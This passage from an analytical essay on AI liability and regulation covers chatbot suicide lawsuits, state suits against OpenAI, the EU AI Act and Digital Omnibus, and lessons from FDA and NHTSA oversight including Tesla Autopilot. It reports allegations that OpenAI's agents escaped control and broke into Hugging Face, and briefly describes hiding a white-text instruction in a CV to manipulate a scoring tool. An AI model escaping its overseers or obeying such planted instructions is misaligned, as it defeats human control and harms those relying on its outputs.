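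This line is hard to apply to a chatbot. A developer designs the training that makes a character affectionate, but the affection appears only in the character's words. In May 2026 Google argued in another suicide case that the changing outputs of chatbots don't suit product liability at all, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

The Garcia ruling was also limited, because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and no appeals court reviewed the decision. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's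 *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement may compensate a family, but when its terms are secret, other developers learn little about which design a court would have found defective.

The case also shows how a harm can go without a legal remedy. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell's therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for the boy's troubles. Without the record of Sewell's conversations on the app, his mother might have had no case.

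In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor critical of the ruling, worries about the opposite error. He expects the ruling to attract more suits. He thinks early victories may give claimants false hope, but also that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". If courts blame chatbots for deaths they didn't cause, developers may withdraw features that help other users.

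### Raine and the coordinated cases

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) argues that courts are unlikely to accept this strict liability claim, since they have usually treated software as a service. It predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases will be decided on whether the chatbot caused the death, which will depend on the facts of each case.

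Similar suits followed, and in February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says. The families point to design decisions that they believe put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

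In July the families' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could reach 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to take years. The same events can also lead to cases in two courts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, while a federal case concerns his. In April a federal judge refused to pause the federal case for the state one, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. At this scale lawsuits lose some of their cost advantage over a rule that every chatbot must meet before release.

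People who never used the product have a harder time in court. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

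### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and sued the company on 16 November 2026 (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition law and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. It does not rely on product liability, which would have fit poorly because some of the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not put on sale.

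The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The case is only weeks old, and the state has not yet proved its allegations.

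Bonta wants civil penalties and court orders to make OpenAI remove the danger. If he wins, a judge may have to decide how OpenAI should contain and monitor its agents. That would be safety regulation, but for a single company and only after an attack. It would also require technical expertise that most courts lack.

Evidence has already been hard to get. Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A court can order the company to produce more, but an ordinary victim would have far less money and staff than his office to seek such an order.

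Other states are suing too. Florida's June suit includes claims of strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each filed its own complaint, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints. Several courts could therefore order different remedies for much the same conduct.

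### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, so it covers AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the new rules apply to products that go on the market after that date.

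The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A national court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the court must presume that a product is defective if the maker refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use, or if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* specifies that this requirement must be intended to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

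A law might require the developer of a triage tool to test it on patients with sepsis. If the developer skipped the test, a patient with sepsis whom the tool ranked too low would no longer need an expert to find the fault inside the model. Showing that the developer broke the rule would establish a defect, unless the developer could prove that the tool was not defective. The patient would still have to show that the low ranking caused the injury, although a court can presume this too if the injury is typical of the defect. The patient could not use this route to a presumption without the testing rule, so liability here depends directly on regulation.

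A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But the maker has a defence, unless national law removes it, if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because the best available tests often miss its faults.

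The directive also leaves out many AI harms. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would need another law.

The European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to sue developers and deployers for carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

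### What insurance can add

Insurance lets a firm pay a yearly premium instead of bearing the risk of a rare disaster. In the earlier example, full cover against a 1% chance of $10 billion of harm would cost at least $100 million. If the insurer lowered the premium for firms with good safeguards, the firm would save money by buying a $20 million safeguard that removed the danger. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the firm's work, because its own money would be at stake.

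But the firm has little reason to buy that much cover. It would pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, and most of the benefit would go to victims it could not have compensated itself. A law could require the firm to insure, as many countries require of drivers, but that would itself be a form of safety regulation, with private insurers doing much of the checking.

Insurers must also be willing to sell cover. Car insurers can set prices from millions of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI. One faulty model may also injure customers of thousands of businesses on the same day, so an insurer can't rely on only a few policyholders making claims at once. Some insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries caused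 by generative AI from general business liability cover. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies in 2025 through Armilla, a start-up, that pay for legal claims when an AI tool performs badly. These policies are better suited to a business whose chatbot gives a customer wrong advice than to a developer whose model might cause a catastrophe.

### Which harms can be left to the courts?

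Lawsuits work best when the victim knows what happened, the evidence survives and the company can pay. Chatbot cases meet these conditions better than most, because conversations leave a written record and some defendants are rich. For a business chatbot that occasionally costs a customer money, liability may be enough. A triage tool also needs the reporting rule described earlier, or few victims will reach court. For an engineered epidemic, damages would come too late and no developer could pay them, so the law has to require safeguards in advance.

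Lawsuits can still be useful where the law requires safeguards. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) weighed regulators' lack of knowledge against the chance that people who cause harm won't be sued or can't pay. Either liability or regulation could be the better choice alone, but using both was generally best. Suppose a regulator requires a $20 million safeguard that suits the average model, and one developer knows that its own model is unusually dangerous. Spending another $15 million on safety would prevent $40 million of harm. The regulator doesn't know to require this, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to do it. If the legislature let compliance with safety rules defeat every claim, the developer would lose that reason.

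## How does the European Union's risk-based product law treat AI?

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI much as other EU laws regulate toys, lifts and medical devices. Makers must show that their product meets broad legal requirements and keep monitoring it after sale. The Act also bans a few uses of AI outright and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, so those duties do not yet apply.

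### The New Legislative Framework

The method dates from 1985, when the EU stopped writing technical detail into many of its product laws. Its current form, adopted in 2008, is the New Legislative Framework. For example, EU law requires that toys not choke children, but does not specify how to measure the danger. A harmonised standard supplies the test, under which no loose part of a toy for children under three may fit completely inside a cylinder roughly as wide as a small child's throat.

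Private standards organisations write these standards at the European Commission's request. If satisfied with a standard, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. When a maker follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its product meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). A maker can ignore the standard, but then has to show in some other way that its toy is safe.

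The next step is conformity assessment, which the makers of many products carry out themselves. For more dangerous products, the maker has to hire a notified body, an outside organisation (often a private company) that a national government has approved for the task. The maker then signs a declaration that the product complies and attaches the CE mark, which allows it to sell the product throughout the EU. The mark is the maker's own claim and does not mean that a government has approved the product. National market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall them.

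The AI Act follows this model, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act benefits from established rules and practices for other products. The EU also had a legal reason for this choice. It can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it broad power over the internal market but no general power to protect fundamental rights, so a law about which products companies may sell was easier to justify than a general law about AI and rights.

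### The Act's categories

| Category | Example | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | No sale or use | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk use | Screening job applicants | Safety duties before and after sale | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product | Software that finds strokes in brain scans | The same duties, checked under the product's own rules | 2 August 2028 |
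| Transparency risk | A customer service chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | Few new duties | – |
| General-purpose model | A large language model | Documentation, with stricter duties for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing, border control and essential services such as credit. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and existing safety law requires a third party to assess that product.

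### A CV-screening tool from design to sale

A tool that scores job applicants from their CVs is high-risk under the Act, because Annex III covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a common format, but never for systems that profile people, for example by using their personal data to predict how well they will work. A company that claims the exception must still register its system in an EU database. Since the Omnibus, it no longer has to include a summary of its reasons there, which makes a doubtful claim harder for outsiders to spot.

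Article 9 requires the company to maintain a risk management system throughout the tool's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. A tool that learned from an employer's past decisions may prefer men, or mark down an applicant who spent two years caring for a child. An employer might use a tool tested on office jobs to hire warehouse staff. The company must reduce these risks, test the tool against metrics it chose in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

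Under Article 10, the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also look for bias. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities, it may need to know their ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act allows the company to use such data if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so an employer could run the same check on its own applicants but does not have to.

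The company must also write technical documentation (Article 11) and keep it for ten years. The tool must log events automatically (Article 12) so that somebody can trace a fault later, for instance by checking which version scored an application. The company and the employer need to keep these logs for only six months unless another law sets a different period, so an applicant who learns a year later that the tool rejected her may find that the logs have been deleted.

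Article 13 requires the company to explain in its instructions to employers how accurate the tool is and when it is likely to fail. The company also has to design the tool so that a person can oversee it (Article 14), and make it accurate, reliable and secure (Article 15). An applicant with almost no skill can attack a tool that scores CVs by adding an instruction to give a high score, typed in white letters on a white page so that the software reads it but a recruiter does not see it.

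If the company built its tool on a larger firm's general-purpose model, it may be unable to explain the model's faults. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply. The Omnibus introduced a fine for breaching this duty.

The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system (its internal procedures for designing and testing the tool) and compares its documentation with the Act's requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need a notified body, and their developers can usually avoid one by fully applying harmonised standards. The CV company signs its declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. It can then sell the tool throughout the EU, although no authority has examined it.

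### After the sale

An employer that buys the tool must follow its instructions, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is being used. A public hospital using the tool to hire nurses must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, but a private company usually doesn't have to. This assessment duty covers only a narrow class of deployers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The Commission has drafted a template for the assessments and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

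The developer has to collect data on the tool's performance and report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination against women would count. But a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and the developer may never discover the discrimination unless employers send back data on whom they interviewed.

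An authority that suspects a fault can demand the documentation and order the company to correct the tool or take it off the market. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €150,000. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms. An order to stop selling would threaten a start-up with one product much more than the fine. Prohibited practices carry a higher maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

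### Outside checks for medical devices

Unlike the CV company, a company that sells software for finding strokes in brain scans typically needs outside approval before it starts selling. EU medical device law usually requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis. The notified body examines the company's evidence and can refuse a certificate, which would keep the software off the market. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment, so the company does not have to go through two separate procedures.

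The emergency triage tool is on the Annex III list, but it probably also counts as a medical device. Under the Omnibus, the developer of a system that falls into both categories follows the procedure for the regulated product. An outside body would therefore probably assess the triage tool, even though Annex III alone would have let its developer do so.

Notified bodies need staff who understand both AI and medicine. Bodies already approved for medical devices can assess compliance with the AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where medical device law, or another product law, already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

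### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* describes how powerful models risked falling outside the product framework during negotiations over the law. The final Act therefore regulates the models themselves. Their developers must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

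Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's failed 2024 bill. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

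Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Code is offered as a comparable tool, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and has been able to seek fines since August 2026. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about computing power and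 test results.

The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal model, so it is unclear how far these duties could have prevented the break-in.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus delayed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess AI.

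The delay will affect some products beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, while a rival released in late December would have to comply. This gives developers a reason to release early and avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

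The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The AI Act's detailed duties no longer apply directly to, for example, a camera system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will have one set of rules, but workers' protection now depends on how well the Commission transfers the AI requirements. The Omnibus requires the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

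A narrower definition of "safety component" applies across regulated products. It excludes AI that only improves convenience or efficiency, unless the AI's failure would endanger people's health and safety.

A ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that creates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that creates child sexual abuse material. A company cannot sell an app intended for either purpose. It also cannot sell a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if people can readily and repeatedly use it to make such material. The European Parliament and Council's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The ban in effect makes safeguards mandatory for these general image generators, and it came into force a year before the duties on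 CV tools. It does not cover people who use such an app privately, because the Act counts only professional users as deployers, so other laws have to deal with private use.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, including hiring tools. It can inspect the developer's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the developer's average daily turnover.

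Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus failed to fix this. She calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time. Her description is largely true for CV-screening tools, whose duties will apply later but in much the same form. The changes for machinery and image generators are more substantial.

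### The missing standards

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they published one standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026, and that the rest were still in development. The CV company can use a quality management standard to organise its testing, but not to decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores is too large.

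The European Commission described some of the difficulties in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. When its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to cover quality management, but decided it was unsuitable, partly because the standard's concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

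Under the Act, the CV company can assess itself without waiting for standards, but it would then have to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means. A careful company may spend a lot on lawyers and still be unsure whether it complies, and a careless one can choose an easy interpretation. The Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. In February 2026 it was not planning to, but it said it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

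### Do product rules suit fundamental rights?

Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the Act combines two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and could fail if it does not account for the structural differences between them. In another version of the article, they warn that this combination may provide too little of both.

*The EU AI Act*, a post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, argues that "thinking in human rights is always thinking in cases." Courts work out what a right means through individual disputes, whereas product rules settle in advance what a maker has to do, often in measurable terms. An engineer can check, for example, whether part of a toy fits in a cylinder. But suppose a CV tool recommends 30% of male applicants for interview and 25% of female applicants. A standard might accept this difference because the women's rate is more than four fifths of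 the men's, a rule of thumb that American regulators use. A European court has no such fixed number. It would consider the job, the reason for the difference and whether the employer had a fairer way to choose, and it might find that the tool discriminates unlawfully even though it meets the standard.

A risk grid can also understate such harm. One lost interview looks minor next to a broken arm, so a developer might rate it as tolerable. But if forty employers use the same tool, the same woman could lose forty interviews for the same bad reason. An employer also cannot justify discriminating against her just by showing that the tool saves time, even though safety engineers routinely weigh a product's benefits against its residual risk.

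Rotolo, Ferrigno and colleagues (2025) try to bring legal reasoning into the risk assessment. Their framework is qualitative and allows conclusions to change when new facts emerge. It resolves conflicts between rights through proportionality analysis, which tests whether a measure that limits a right is suitable and necessary, and whether its benefits outweigh the harm to that right. The CV company could use this approach to decide, for example, whether checking for ethnic bias justifies collecting sensitive data. Its risk assessment would then be more like a court's reasoning, but the company would still be judging its own product.

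A better reply to Almada and Petit is that product law does not have to protect rights on its own. An employer remains bound by discrimination law whether or not its tool has a CE mark. Rejected applicants often lack evidence, which the Act can help supply. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the developer's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the company if necessary. Applicants can complain to that authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation from the employer. The Act also requires the tool to be tested before it is used on applicants. A rough product rule can be useful for these purposes, provided judges do not treat the CE mark as proof that a tool is fair.

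### Who decides what compliance means?

Critics also object to how much the Act leaves to private companies. A company that makes a CV-screening tool, for example, classifies the tool itself, chooses the tests, judges the remaining risk and declares that it has complied. It has an interest in a favourable answer at each step, and job applicants, who bear most of the harm, have no part in the process.

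Defenders of self-assessment can reply that it is normal for many products and that companies face fines for false declarations. If every hiring tool needed an outside check, harmless tools would wait in a long queue, and the notified bodies would still be paid by the companies they assess. This is a reasonable case for letting most developers assess themselves, but it relies on authorities inspecting enough tools to make a false declaration risky, and member states' delays in setting up supervision were one of the official reasons for the Omnibus.

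The dispute over standards is similar. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee writing the AI standards. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the group argued that the people writing them should be as open as public lawmakers are required to be.

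The European Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the results. Seven of its officials follow the committee's discussions but cannot vote, and anybody can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The EU also pays organisations representing consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses to take part in setting standards. The Commission cannot dictate a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the Commission cites it.

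These are real checks on the final text, but they are weaker while the committee is writing it, because each refusal would add to a delay that has already forced the EU to postpone the law. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But outsiders cannot check whether the committee is balanced, because its own task group ran the survey, the Commission holds no official figures, and the membership list does not show who employs the experts.

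On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration. Two days later she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had still asked the Commission to make the process more open.

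## What can be learned from the rules for drugs, medical devices and cars?

The EU's AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess their own products. American car makers also assess their own products, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before it can be sold. Both methods already apply to some AI. The FDA authorises software that reads medical scans, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software since 2021.

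### Why a veto produces evidence

A company with a promising molecule tests it first on animals and then on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients with the disease. The company then sends the FDA a huge file of trial results and manufacturing data, and the agency decides whether the company may market the drug.

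Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call this method approval regulation. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. Without the tests, the regulator would have little to base its decision on, and a firm could ignore bad results if it didn't need permission to sell the drug.

Suppose a company thinks its new drug has a 50% chance of working. Doctors and patients can't easily tell whether it works, so it would earn $800 million from sales either way. A trial that would settle the question costs $100 million. If the company runs the trial and drops the drug if it fails, it can expect to earn $400 million minus the $100 million for the trial, or $300 million. If it may sell the drug untested, it earns the full $800 million, so it skips the trial. If a regulator can veto the sale of an untested drug, skipping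 the trial earns nothing, so the company runs it. But if the drug had only a 10% chance of working, the company would lose $20 million on average by running the trial, so the veto would lead it to abandon a drug that might have helped people.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that new drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs the FDA to trust it when it next applies for approval. Fines give regulators much less leverage. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, observes that these companies often treat fines as an ordinary budget item.

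AI Now considers the knowledge that drug approval produces to be as important as the safety of any one drug. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies similarly know little about how their products work, and they currently have less reason to find out.

The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The agency can still change a drug's label or remove it from the market, but by then patients depend on the drug and the company is earning money from it.

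The United States took decades to build this system. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them only after they had gone on sale. Premarket review followed in the 1930s, after a series of crises, but companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Pharmacology, statistics and the design of clinical trials developed over the same period, and the FDA could not have set its present standards without them.

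### AI medical devices

The FDA requires full premarket approval only for the riskiest medical devices. Most AI devices reach the market by a shorter route, called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

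If an older software product finds 90% of strokes in a set of stored brain scans and a new one finds 91% with no more false alarms, the new product's maker has a good case for FDA clearance. The maker may not need a trial that follows patients to see whether they recover better. The older product may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a long line of products can rest on evidence about the first. When a low- or moderate-risk device has no predecessor, the FDA can classify it as a new type, and later makers can compare their products with it.

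The FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, most of them for radiology. An agency can evidently review many AI products if each has a defined task. The list is weaker evidence that the devices help patients. Tests on stored scans cannot show whether a hospital's scanner produces unusual images, or whether a busy radiologist ignores the software's warnings. AI Now argues that regulators should judge an AI system's benefits alongside its safety, because nobody can tell whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what the product achieves.

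Software also changes more often than drugs. A developer may want to retrain its stroke model on scans from new hospitals, and a significant change would normally require a new application. Since 2022, American law has let the developer submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan describes each kind of change, how the developer will test it and what result it must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

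A plan for the stroke software might allow retraining as long as each new version finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of 2,000 scans. The plan would not let the developer add tumour detection, because that would be a new use. This is a sensible way to handle changes to AI products after sale, but the developer has to know in advance what it will change and how to measure the result.

### Cars and self-certification

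NHTSA writes safety standards for cars, but it does not approve a car before sale. The maker certifies that the car complies. NHTSA can then test cars, audit the maker's evidence and seek a recall. It can also act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety even if the car meets every standard.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal, went into service under these rules. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after certifying that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply to such a car. Under a system like the FDA's, the agency would have settled that question before the cars entered service.

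Self-certification works best where a standard exists and a laboratory can test whether a product meets it. A carmaker, for example, can crash a car into a barrier and measure the force on a dummy's chest. But no federal standard specified how well a driver-assistance system must keep its driver attentive, so when Tesla sold such a system, NHTSA had to rely on its authority to act on defects.

### The Autopilot investigation

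Tesla's Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver had to supervise Autopilot constantly. NHTSA began investigating after Teslas using Autopilot crashed where emergency crews were working.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. Most of the rest fell into three groups. In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, in 145 the car lost traction on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off Autosteer while the cruise control stayed on.

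The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. Where the driver's response was recorded, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's own test of attention. The safeguard worked as Tesla designed it but did not keep them watching the road.

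NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot let drivers use it in many conditions but did little to check that they were paying attention. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much.

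NHTSA's investigation did not establish that Autopilot caused more crashes per mile than ordinary driving. Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of each crash. It had strong evidence that attentive drivers could have avoided many of them, which was enough to find a defect.

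### The recall and what followed

Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot under NHTSA investigation doubts recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's findings. Tesla still agreed to add warnings and checks, and it delivered them as a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage.

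NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes Tesla made to Autopilot. Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them higher on the screen. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made the checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that would switch off cruise control as well whenever a driver accidentally overrode the steering, so that the car slowed and the driver noticed.

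On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the fix worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, nine of them frontal. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between cars with and without the fix in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had also released updates for slippery roads and for some high-speed turn-lane crashes without including them in the recall.

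Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". The test with the covered camera supports him on one part of the fix. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence by themselves, because two million cars will have some crashes even if a fix prevents many others. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which is needed to compare crash rates.

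By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a far higher share than regulators could expect if every owner had to bring in the car. But a software recall can reach nearly every product and still leave the original danger in place, so the percentage of updated cars is a poor measure of success.

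The same difficulty has arisen with Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo recalled its software because the cars could pass school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents in a new NHTSA inquiry happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

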